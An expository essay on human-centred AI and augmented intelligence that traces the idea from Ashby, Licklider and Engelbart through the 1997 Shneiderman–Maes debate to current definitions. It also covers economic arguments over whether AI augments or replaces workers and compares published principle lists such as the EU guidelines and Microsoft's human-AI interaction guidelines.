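# Human-centred AI and augmented intelligence: what the design vision requires and how it can be specified

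## What are human-centred AI and augmented intelligence?

Human-centred AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence that gives priority to the values, needs and control of the people who use it or are affected by it. Augmented intelligence, also called intelligence augmentation or intelligence amplification, is the older and narrower aim of using machines to strengthen human thinking and decisions. A digital camera illustrates both. It measures the light, sets the exposure and focuses, which photographers once did by hand. The photographer still decides what to photograph and when, and can override the settings on a good camera. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman uses this example in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, and adds that more advanced cameras tend to give their users more control.

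A camera that sets the exposure is automating that task. Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. The same device can automate and augment at once. The hard part is deciding which tasks to hand over and who can take them back, and people were arguing about that well before computers could do much.

### Where augmentation comes from

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), wrote of amplifying intelligence in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He argued that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right element from a set of possibilities, and that intelligence tests mostly score people on how well they select. Machines can amplify a power of selection, so it seems to follow that they can amplify intellectual power, much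 as engines amplify muscle. The argument leaves open whether the person or the machine does the selecting. Ashby was willing to say that a sealed box that kept giving correct answers showed the behavioural equivalent of high intelligence, and such a box might strengthen its owner's thinking or make it unnecessary.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership between people and computers, modelled on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. Licklider contrasted this with the large automated systems of his day, in which human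 operators mostly did whatever engineers had been unable to automate.

Licklider's evidence came from trying to record what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. When he compared six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures and then a few seconds seeing the answer. Worse, he noticed that he was choosing problems according to how much clerical work they involved. One man's observations of himself are weak evidence, as Licklider admitted, but they explain why he wanted computers to take over the plotting and converting, so that scientists could ask different questions.

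Licklider expected machines eventually to outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he offered symbiosis as the way to work until then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be able to do much military thinking alone by about 1980. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though Licklider remarked that the 15 might be 10 or 500. His case for keeping people in the partnership therefore depends on what machines cannot yet do, and he does not argue that people ought to stay in charge of machines that think better than they do.

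Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote at the Stanford Research Institute, started further back. Nobody, he pointed out, tackles a complicated problem with bare mental ability. People rely on four kinds of help that their culture has built up:

- artefacts, the physical objects with which they handle things and symbols;
- language, meaning the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them;
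- methodology, the procedures and strategies for organising work on a problem;
- training, which brings a person's skill with the other three to the point where they are of use.

Engelbart called the combination an H-LAM/T system: a Human using Language, Artefacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. Even an office worker with a pencil and a filing cabinet is an example.

Engelbart used the writing of a memo as an example. Someone has to plan it, develop the subject matter, compose the text, produce a copy and distribute it. For a one-paragraph memo the first three steps can happen in the head, while a long one needs paper and several drafts. The writer coordinates all these steps through what Engelbart called an executive capability, the habits and rules of thumb for deciding what to do next. Suppose the writer gets a new typewriter with a stylus that reads lines from an old draft and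 types them out again (an early picture of copy and paste). The typewriter directly speeds up only copying, but a writer who can rearrange text easily can also put thoughts down in any order and sort them afterwards, attempt a more complex argument, and keep files for use in several pieces of work at once. The change affects every higher-level task that involves composing text, and the new ways of working can then make use of lower-level abilities that had been idle.

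This is why Engelbart set out to improve the whole system. A new tool matters only through the process in which somebody uses it. A designer who timed only the stylus would miss most of the gain, and a much better machine might achieve very little for an untrained person who kept using the old methods. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of the report, Engelbart (1963) stated the general principle that improving a system's performance requires treating its parts as interacting elements. He also conceded that no existing theory could evaluate the performance of such a system, so researchers would have to build versions and try them out.

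### Designing for users, and the 1997 debate

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces human-centred design to a more practical problem during the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when manufacturers still designed machines mainly for experts and often neglected everyone else's needs. Donald Norman and others proposed starting from the user instead. Engineering had already made a similar change. Before the Second World War, operators had to adapt to machines, mostly through skill and training, but after it engineers began to adapt machines to operators. In computing, the new approach contributed to the fields of human-computer interaction and user experience.

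Shneiderman contributed the idea of "direct manipulation", a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can undo it. Dragging a file to a picture of a bin is a familiar example. In 1997 he defended the idea in public debates with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who thought it was reaching its limits. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

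Maes wanted software agents, which are programs that learn a user's habits and interests, keep running while the user does something else, and act without being asked. Her group had built one called Kasbah that traded second-hand goods. A student could tell it to sell a CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9, and it would do the haggling. Kasbah was a modest forerunner of today's AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little or no instruction between steps. Maes argued that the web was too large and too changeable to lay out on a screen, that most new users had little training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She also said there were jobs she didn't want to do, such as repairing her car's engine, even with a perfect interface.

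Shneiderman's best example was a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, but the chart showed many cases well past that. It also showed odd lines of dots, which his team took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed drug arrests from a single county, which officials had processed together. He argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate a pattern like that, which the eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His deeper objection was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages everybody to blame the computer, whereas users who can predict what a command will do can take responsibility for the result.

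Shneiderman and Maes ended up agreeing more than the framing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to good interfaces, and said users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive algorithms could be useful underneath a predictable interface, as they are under the bonnet of a car. Maes noted that part of their disagreement came from the problems they chose. Shneiderman worked with professionals and tidy databases, while Maes worked with untrained people and the web. She had deliberately picked tasks where a mistake, such as recommending the wrong page, does little harm. Her case is therefore significantly limited, because it doesn't cover settings such as hospitals and cockpits.

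Maes and Shneiderman did not settle the question of responsibility. In the position statements for one of their debates (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*), Maes looked forward to people no longer having to take responsibility for every move the computer makes. On stage, she said that people should take responsibility for their agents and that she saw no special problem with this. But the owner of a Kasbah agent did not choose its individual offers and could not have predicted them, so it takes some argument to show that she is responsible for them in the same way as for dragging a file to the bin.

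Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was itself a sort of agent. While they talked, a colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was taking pictures with it, and almost all of them came out blurred. Wexelblat didn't know that the camera focused on a narrow area in the middle of the frame, which mostly showed the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, for not explaining this, Wexelblat, as the user, and the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

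An engineer who wanted to define the manufacturer's share would write a requirement. A requirement states what a system must do or be, worded so that people can tell whether it is met. One example is "The viewfinder marks the area in focus before the shutter opens." A specification is the full set of requirements for a system, in ordinary or mathematical language. Verification means checking, by proof or test, that the system meets its specification.

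### Who is at the centre?

The phrase "human-centred AI" caught on some twenty years after the debate. Xu's history starts in 2018, when Stanford University founded an institute of that name, and continues with several frameworks from 2019 and 2020. Xu wrote one of the earliest, and Shneiderman wrote another, which treats automation and human control as separate dimensions. The 1980s rules needed rethinking because AI behaves differently from ordinary software, which does the same thing each time. An AI system's output is probabilistic, its behaviour can shift as it learns, and it may start actions that nobody asked for. This removes much of the predictability that direct manipulation relied on. Shneiderman's view had hardened too. In his later essay, he calls it dangerous to begin design from machine autonomy, and cites stock-market flash crashes and the two Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

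All current definitions require AI to serve people, but they differ over which people. Xu's is broad and puts everyone the system affects at the centre. Under it, developers should build AI for and with humans, so that it empowers them and does not harm or replace them, at every level from the single user through the organisation to society. IBM stated in its 2018 principles that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, which puts the person working with the system at the centre. In his essay, Shneiderman similarly wants designers to keep users at the centre of attention and to amplify human agency, although he also worries about the effects on everyone else. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to promote "human-centric" and trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. The Act therefore puts holders of rights at the centre,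 including those who may never use the system.

Suppose a program helps a bank officer decide on mortgages. If it is clear, fast and easy to overrule, it largely satisfies a definition centred on the user, even though an applicant may still get a worse deal because of where she lives. Xu's definition includes people affected by the program, so designers have to weigh the applicant's interests along with the bank's and the officer's. Under the European approach, she has a right not to suffer discrimination, and the officer's satisfaction does not offset a breach of it. None of these definitions is a requirement, because nobody could tell from the wording alone whether the mortgage program meets it. Longer lists of principles are attempts to fix this. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest has questioned what "human-centred AI" means at all.

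Medicine has gone furthest in making "augmented intelligence" an official term. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, adopted a policy under that name in 2018. According to HealthDay's *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018), the AMA considered the term better suited to health care than "artificial intelligence" because the tools should enhance the decisions of physicians and patients. The AMA's current page on the subject, *Augmented intelligence in medicine*, still uses the term and defines it as "a conceptualization of artificial intelligence that focuses on AI's assistive role". Confusingly, both terms are abbreviated to "AI", and the AMA does not always use its preferred one. One of its press releases is titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*.

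Augmented intelligence is the same kind of technology as other AI. AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of surveyed physicians used "augmented intelligence" in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023, most commonly to summarise medical research and document care. Doctors used to do these jobs themselves, so much of this augmentation is also automation. The AMA's term describes how it hopes the tools will fit into a doctor's work.

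The AMA's newest guidance fits the term "augmented intelligence" even less well. On 13 October 2026 it released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, which may include triage and diagnosis. As Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, its central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence", and that authority and oversight can change as the evidence does. The framework is not binding, but it gives the AMA a procedure for granting clinical authority, which a purely assistive tool would not need. A month later the federal agency that runs Medicare published its own plans, under the Trump administration's preferred term, "clinical super intelligence". According to National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, the agency stressed that the technology will not replace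 the relationship between doctor and patient. The AMA chose its own term to convey a similar assurance.

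## Can augmenting people be told apart from replacing them?

Technology companies offer much the same assurance as the doctors' association. In May 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that his company wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". "Augment, do not replace" is the best-known slogan of human-centred AI, but designers could follow it as a rule, or lawmakers enforce it, only if someone could look at a tool and tell whether it augments people or replaces them.

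Suppose ten clerks at an insurance company handle 100 claims a day, ten each. The company buys a tool that doubles each clerk's output to 20. If 100 claims a day keep coming in, the company needs only five clerks, and five lose their jobs. If the number rises to 220, perhaps because quicker service draws customers away from competitors, it needs eleven and hires one more. More generally, if a tool multiplies each clerk's output by *g* and the workload grows by a factor of *d*, the number of clerks needed is multiplied by *d*/*g*. The designer influences *g*, but *d* depends mostly on customers, competitors and prices, so the software's design alone does not determine whether jobs are lost or added.

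Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, quotes Altman's post as an example of comforting talk and concludes that AI's effect on labour is a property of the economy, not of AI. An example in *The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), gives this some support. Jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, and air travel then grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. But Tadepalli's conclusion goes a bit too far. The larger *g* becomes, the more demand has to grow to keep ten clerks in work, and a tool that settles claims entirely by itself needs no clerks at any volume. In that extreme case, the tool's design does determine whether clerks are replaced. The slogan is hard to apply to the many tools that do part of a job.

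### The incentive to automate

Brynjolfsson thinks the distinction matters because it affects people's bargaining power. People can insist on a share of what they help to produce while machines complement them, because they remain indispensable, but they lose that power once machines can replace them. A rich, fully automated society could still choose to support them, but their income would depend on decisions made by whoever controlled the machines, which they would have little means of changing. He calls this situation the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

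Brynjolfsson argues that technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers all have reasons to favour replacing people over augmenting them. A professor who needs a project for a graduate student can pick a task that people already do, because that proves it is possible. A manager can swap a machine into an existing process and measure the saving without redesigning the business. The American tax system also favours machines. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the first also generates payroll taxes and income taxes on wages.

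Brynjolfsson also thinks copying people is unambitious. If Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but their health would have been much worse than ours. Most of the value created since then has come from things nobody could make before.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's skill can augment other people. London taxi drivers typically spent three or four years memorising the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and taxi drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could now do the work. Computers and the internet mostly did things that people could not do, so they are usually considered augmentation, but they increased inequality because educated workers were best placed to use them. Agrawal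 and colleagues conclude that the effect on inequality depends on whose skills a machine copies and whose it complements. They leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains, which was a large part of Brynjolfsson's worry.

### Five kinds of technology

The most careful attempt to distinguish augmenting people from replacing them is *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project. It defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". By its account, expertise is well paid when it is needed and few people have it. A school crossing guard and an air traffic controller both prevent collisions, but the guard earns about $40,000 a year and the controller about $145,000, mainly because a new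 guard needs no more than three days of training.

They then sort technologies into five kinds. Four of their examples come from electrical work and one from medicine.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper instead of a hand tool | More useful, but greater output may lower prices and pay | Ambiguous |
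| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster model of the electric stripper | As above | Ambiguous |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Existing expertise loses its value | No |
| Task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Installers need new expertise | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen sensor that lets a technician do a job that once took several specialists | Newcomers gain and established workers may lose | Ambiguous |

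The clerks' tool is labour-augmenting, so Acemoglu and colleagues would class it as ambiguous. They therefore reject the slogan as most people understand it, because making workers better at their present tasks does not guarantee more demand for those workers or higher pay. Their test is whether a technology creates new tasks, and they chose it for historical reasons. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940, and Acemoglu and colleagues credit this new work with offsetting much of the automation over the same period.

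Three hypothetical tools for aircraft mechanics show how the categories apply to AI. The first shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's knowledge. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults, but also lets junior mechanics compete with senior ones. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no established workers to undercut. Only the third is unequivocally pro-worker, and the paper acknowledges that such tools may be relatively rare.

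Even its supporters find the strict definition hard to apply consistently. Broadband Breakfast's *MIT Professors Argue for ‘Pro Worker-AI’ Plan In New Paper* (2026) reports that, at the paper's launch, the researchers compared pro-worker AI to a mathematician's calculator and a logger's chainsaw. Both seem to be labour-augmenting, and therefore ambiguous. The working definition in MIT Sloan's *What is pro-worker AI?* requires only that generative AI complement people and augment their skills, so the cable stripper would meet it.

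Acemoglu and colleagues name several reasons why companies may build too little pro-worker AI:

- Managers may automate in order to weaken a union, or to recover "rents", the part of workers' pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Shareholders can gain from this even when it makes the firm less productive.
- The leading AI companies already know how to sell automation software, and start-ups tend to build what those companies will buy.
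- Much of the field has made a goal of artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that exceed people at everything, and a tool that helps an electrician looks like a distraction from it.

*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that it has no authoritative estimates of how much investment goes in each direction and relies on anecdotes. Its Brookings abstract says that the failures lead to systematic underinvestment, whereas the working-paper version says only that they "may lead to underinvestment".

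Their nine policy directions start with health care and education, where government has the most leverage because it funds 43 per cent of America's health spending and 92 per cent of its school spending. They would also equalise the taxes on hiring people and buying software, enforce competition law, offer prizes for useful inventions, and give workers more control over expertise that companies use to train AI. Research grants could help to explain why some pairings of people and AI do better than either alone while others do worse. They would also loosen occupational licensing, so that a nurse practitioner with good tools could do more of a doctor's work. They note that the American Medical Association has resisted this for decades. Looser licensing would also help to spread expertise-levelling technology, which by their own classification may or may not be pro-worker. The remaining two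 directions are to build AI expertise in government and to give workers a voice in how AI is developed.

### Can anyone act on the category?

Joshua Gans, one of the economists who had answered Brynjolfsson, wrote that the paper annoyed him. He sees a paradox in its definition. Expanding people's capabilities makes those capabilities less scarce, but expertise normally has to be scarce to become more valuable. Teaching, which is Gans's own job, makes expertise more equal. People who could read benefited when few others could, and universal schooling ended that advantage, but nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers.

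The paradox can be resolved because demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. This happened with data science, a job title that dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. So the category has examples, but they can stop qualifying. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that today's trainee spacecraft mechanics will be established workers in a few years, and may then resent a tool that trains their competitors faster. The same kind of software would then belong in a different row of the table.

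They also have a partial answer on education. They say that "pro-worker" does not mean "socially desirable", so technologies outside the category can still be good for society. Their definition therefore doesn't require them to oppose literacy. But a lawmaker who promoted only technology that was pro-worker in the strict sense would neglect some of the most beneficial options. Gans is right that this is an odd result for a label that sounds like a recommendation.

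Gans's more practical objection is that nobody can predict which category a tool will end up in. He takes the paper's example of an AI that works out what each pupil finds difficult and suggests how to group the class. The paper suggests that schools might want to hire more teachers as a result. Gans replies that the tool might equally let more people teach well, which would make it expertise-levelling. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sides with Gans and recalls that people expected cash machines to eliminate bank tellers' jobs. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

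Acemoglu and colleagues largely concede that pro-worker AI is hard to tell apart from other AI by its technology. They describe an assistant for cleaners that suggests the right product for a grease stain and checks by camera that the job is done. They compare it with the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technologically similar and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They cannot say whether employers will also use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance. Later they write that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology", and that it is hard to target such work in the abstract.

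Lawmakers could make enforceable rules about who receives the camera's records and whether a manager may use them to dismiss someone, because these things can be checked and intentions cannot. A rule that the insurance company must retrain any clerk whose post it cuts would also be enforceable. Such rules would govern how an employer uses a tool, without requiring anyone to decide in advance whether the tool augments or replaces people.

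Gans also complains that none of the nine policies has an obvious link to a market failure. That is too harsh, at least about tax. If a machine and a worker can do a job at similar cost and the tax system makes the machine cheaper, companies have a reason to automate that is unrelated to productivity. Acemoglu has since put the US tax advantage for machines at 20 to 25 per cent, according to Yeni Akit's *Daron Acemoğlu, Nature'a yazdı*, a Turkish report on his article in Nature. The economists' best policies are those that, like removing this advantage, do not require officials to decide whether a technology augments or replaces people. Brynjolfsson had recommended broad incentives because he thought it unlikely that any official could define in advance which innovations augment people.

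### What happens to the user's own abilities

Olivia Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, drops jobs as the measure and looks at what a tool does to the mind of the person using it. For Guest, AI is any relationship in which a machine appears to take over some human cognitive labour, so an abacus can count. Such a relationship may be of three types:

- replacement, which is neutral and typically leaves people's abilities as they were;
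- enhancement, which is beneficial and develops new skill;
- displacement, which is harmful and causes people to lose a skill or never acquire it.

These categories can overlap, and the same object can belong to different ones for different people. A child who knows the symbols but cannot yet add can get the right answer from a calculator and learn nothing about addition. This is mostly displacement, and it is why schools keep calculators away from children who are still learning arithmetic. An adult who can already add loses almost nothing and gets the answer sooner. Guest calls the adult's case probable enhancement in the text but replacement in a table, and it is harmless under either label.

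Designers can apply this test by finding out whether the intended users already have the skill, then checking later whether they still have it. A clerk with 20 years' experience may still be able to judge a claim without the tool, while a new colleague who has only ever approved its suggestions may not. The company could check by giving both of them a few claims to settle unaided. Experiments would be needed to establish how often people lose skills in this way.

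Guest applies the test unevenly, however. The alarm clock counts as neutral replacement, although it put knocker-uppers, who woke people for a living, out of work. The electronic computer counts as displacement because it replaced the people, often women, who did calculations by hand. Guest seems to consider the effect on the user in the first case and on the worker in the second. Guest also classes all three modern examples (language models for essays, image generators and chatbots for companionship) as displacement, without considering what the user could already do. Someone who writes well and uses a language model to draft a routine letter seems similar to the adult with the calculator.

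Agrawal and colleagues describe a harder case, a British landscaper who struggled to write to customers. His mentor set up a language model to turn "Sally I am starts work at yours monday from dave" into a polite, correctly punctuated email. The three economists see this as removing a barrier to work. The landscaper resembles the child in Guest's view, because the software does his writing and he does not learn to write. Both can be right because they measure different things, and a designer who wanted to augment him would have to decide whether his business or his literacy came first.

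### The people behind the tool

Guest also objects to the phrase "human-centred". All AI depends on human thought, so in one sense it cannot be centred on anything else, but much of this thought is hidden. Guest compares today's systems with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" that toured from the late 18th century with a person concealed in its cabinet. Amazon gave the same name to a platform where people do small tasks for pennies or dollars. Guest argues that chatbots depend on badly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, who refine the output, and on everyone whose writing went into the training data without their knowledge. A company can design carefully for the person at the screen and call the product human-centred while keeping all these other people hidden.

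Someone defending the phrase could reply that the broader definitions cover these workers. Xu's includes everyone the system affects, which surely includes a person who labels data for it all day. The charge is more damaging to definitions centred on the user, such as IBM's. A defender could add that people who prepared training data last year are not doing the system's work while it runs, as the chess player hidden in the cabinet was. They are more like the factory workers who made a camera, and whether their employer treated them decently is a separate question from whether the camera is any good. That seems fair, but it only helps if whoever adopts the broad definition also asks who did the work and on what terms.

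The economists face the same problem. One of the existing tools that Acemoglu and colleagues consider probably pro-worker is Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers, which has reportedly halved the time engineers take to write a maintenance report. It learned from reports that engineers had written by hand. But they also warn against training AI on employees' expert work, and remark that few people would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. The insurance company would probably train its tool on its clerks' past decisions. If claims then stayed at 100 a day, five of those clerks would lose their jobs to software they had helped to train.

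## Which principles have been proposed, and where do they conflict?

A bank that wants its mortgage program to be human-centred can choose among several published lists of principles. The European Union's AI Act refers back to one of them, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group appointed by the Commission wrote. The group set seven requirements, and for the bank they would mean roughly this:

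- human agency and oversight: the loan officer can make an informed decision, and someone supervises the program;
- technical robustness and safety: the program is accurate, and the bank has a fallback plan for when it fails;
- privacy and data governance: the bank controls who can see applicants' data and checks its quality;
- transparency: applicants know they are dealing with AI and get an explanation that suits them;
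- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the program has no unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it;
- societal and environmental well-being: the bank considers society, future generations and other living beings;
- accountability: auditors can examine the program, and an applicant whom it wrongs can get redress.

Despite their name, these requirements are non-binding principles that accompany the binding rules, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27*, which is part of the Act's preamble. However, Article 14 of the Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. In 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a checklist that developers can use to assess themselves.

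*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) sets out a research agenda. Its 26 authors, who include Shneiderman and Xu, answered questionnaires, ranked the results and condensed them at a one-day online meeting in July 2021. They want AI that serves human well-being, is responsibly designed, respects privacy, follows human-centred methods of design and evaluation, is subject to governance and oversight, and respects people's cognitive capacities when it interacts with them. The questions about well-being are the most useful to a designer, including how a tool shifts risks from some people to others and whether those at risk can do anything about it. The bank, for example, would have to work out who is harmed by a wrong refusal.

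Xu proposes nine categories of principles: human augmentation, human controllability, ethical alignment, user experience, human-led collaboration, transparency and explainability, accountability and responsibility, safety and reliability, and sustainability. Under these, the bank would strengthen the officer's judgement, leave the final decision to her and keep a record of who decided what. The categories overlap, since human controllability and human-led collaboration both keep a person in charge, although Xu makes the same complaint about existing principles.

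*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), from a Microsoft team, is narrower in scope. It offers 18 guidelines, mostly about what happens on the screen, grouped by when they apply: at the start, during use, when the system is wrong, and over time. A music service that writes "we think you'll like" is following the guideline to make clear how well the system works. The bank's designers could start on these at once by showing how often the program errs, letting the officer correct an applicant's income easily, and telling her when an update changes what the program can do.

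The team began with 168 candidate guidelines from products, articles and research papers, and grouped them into 35 concepts. They dropped those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too specific ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members tried these out on 13 products and cut the list to 18, which 49 design practitioners then tested against 20 popular products. The team had found few examples of "fallback to a human where appropriate" and folded it into a broader guideline about doing less when in doubt. Their method favours what companies already do, since it cannot distinguish practices that are rare because they matter little from those that companies neglect.

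The table shows where the four lists agree.

| Theme | Seven requirements | Six challenges | Nine categories | 18 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Agency and oversight | Governance and oversight | Controllability; human-led collaboration | Easy dismissal and correction; global controls |
| Explanation | Transparency | Part of responsible design | Transparency and explainability | Make clear what the system can do, how well, and why it acted |
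| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of responsible design | Part of ethical alignment | Mitigate social biases |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Part of ethical alignment | Part of global controls |
| Safety | Robustness and safety | Part of well-being | Safety and reliability | Do less when in doubt |
| Accountability | Accountability | Part of responsible design | Accountability and responsibility | None |
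| Environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Part of well-being | Sustainability | None |
| Augmentation | Part of agency | Part of human-AI interaction | Human augmentation | None |

The lists agree on a lot, but they are not independent. Xu helped write the six challenges and cites both the European guidelines and Microsoft's.

### What colleagues can supply

In *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, Herrmann (2024) looked for such lists more systematically. He searched Google Scholar for work from 2014 to 2024 that contained "human-centered artificial intelligence" and a phrase such as "design principles", and found 795 different papers. He removed those that were not in English, and older ones with fewer than two citations a year, which left 576. Of these, 46 had titles that suggested an overview of principles, and only 13 did more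 than reuse somebody else's list. He found five more through their references, for a total of 18.

Herrmann extracted 44 aspects from these 18 papers and sorted them into eight groups: transparency, autonomy, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, benefits and well-being, and variance. Variance, which has no heading of its own in the four lists, means offering several outputs and making clear that any one of them may be imperfect. The number of groups has little significance in itself, because Herrmann chose this level of detail to compare them with eight older heuristics, or rules of thumb, from socio-technical design. This tradition treats people, their organisation and their technology as one system to be designed together.

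Herrmann and his colleagues derived the heuristics from 17 papers and checked them against 306 problems recorded in 13 cases, in settings such as health care, manufacturing and education. Only one case involved AI. Under the heuristics, an organisation should make work visible, let people vary how they do it, support communication, provide the right information, balance effort against benefit, match demands to skills, allocate tasks efficiently and supply reliable technology. Visibility accounted for over a fifth of the links the researchers drew between heuristics and problems, more than any other heuristic.

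Visibility resembles transparency, but it can come from people as well as software. Suppose the mortgage program recommends refusing an applicant with a good income, and the officer cannot see why. Under Microsoft's guidelines, the designer would add an explanation to the screen. Herrmann would also give the officer a data analyst to call. The analyst might know that the program learned from very few self-employed borrowers, which a breakdown of this applicant's score would not show. Herrmann adds that someone may trust a system because a colleague vouches for it. This is a reason to protect informal conversation at work, though misplaced trust can spread in the same way.

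The older tradition also treats oversight as work that takes effort and can be stressful. The European requirement calls for proper oversight but does not specify who will have time for it. If the bank gives an officer 40 applications a day and ten minutes to check each one, she needs almost seven hours for checking alone. Under Herrmann's heuristics, the bank would have to count those hours and consider what she gets in return. He thinks people may accept some inefficiency because they value being in control for its own sake, but the bank must still decide how much inefficiency to pay for.

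### Where the principles pull apart

Herrmann points out that accuracy, which he classes under safety, can conflict with variance. The extent of the conflict depends on the task. A monthly loan repayment has one correct figure, so if a program offered three different figures, at least two would be wrong, whereas a letter to the applicant has many good versions. Medical diagnosis is a harder case. Suppose a program's first suggestion is right 60 per cent of the time, and its top three include the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A doctor who can order a test to tell them apart is better off with all three, but a worried patient at home may not be. Someone has to decide whether "accurate" refers to the first suggestion or the top three before anyone can say that variance reduces accuracy.

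Xu mentions two more conflicts, one between explanation and performance and the other between privacy and personalisation. As an example of the first, the bank might have to choose between a simple scorecard that judges 88 per cent of applications correctly and a complex model that judges 91 per cent correctly. Over 10,000 applications the model makes 300 fewer mistakes, but nobody can give the people it turns down an exact reason. The European requirement of transparency favours the scorecard and the requirement of accuracy favours the model. Amershi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations may matter less for film and music recommendations than for medical or financial decisions. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues note that complex explanations can lead people to trust a system too much.

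Personalisation needs data, so Microsoft's guideline to learn from the user's behaviour conflicts with Herrmann's heuristics, which call for collecting as little personal data as possible. A photo organiser in the Microsoft study handled this by letting users turn on their location history so that the software could group pictures by place. That is a decent solution as long as the person who gives up the data is also the one who benefits, but it gives no choice to friends who appear in the pictures.

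The same condition applies to a more mathematical solution. Eric Horvitz, one of the Microsoft team, proposed in 1999 that software should compare the expected gains and losses of acting on a guess with those of waiting for the user. Suppose a calendar assistant can add a meeting by itself. A right guess saves the user *b* seconds, and a wrong one makes her spend *c* seconds fixing the mistake. If the guess has a probability *p* of being right, the assistant should act when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 90, it should act only when it is more than 90 per cent sure.

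The formula works because *b* and *c* both measure the same person's time in seconds. When the mortgage program acts without waiting, the officer saves ten minutes, but the applicant may lose a house if the program is wrong. The formula doesn't determine how many of the officer's minutes one wrongful refusal is worth, but it can still be applied once someone decides that.

Ozmen Garibay and colleagues describe a real case in which the user and the person affected had different interests. An algorithm suggested that a patient had a high risk of overdose. The doctors could hardly evaluate it and wanted to prevent overdoses, so they generally accepted its advice, and the patient did not get adequate pain treatment. The patient confronted the company and eventually discovered that prescriptions for the patient's dog had skewed the result. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how the work of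 correcting an error can fall on the person with the least power to do it. Under Microsoft's guidelines, the doctors should have been able to see why the score was high and correct it, which might have been enough. But if they had been content with the score, nothing in those guidelines would have helped the patient, while the European requirement of accessible redress would have.

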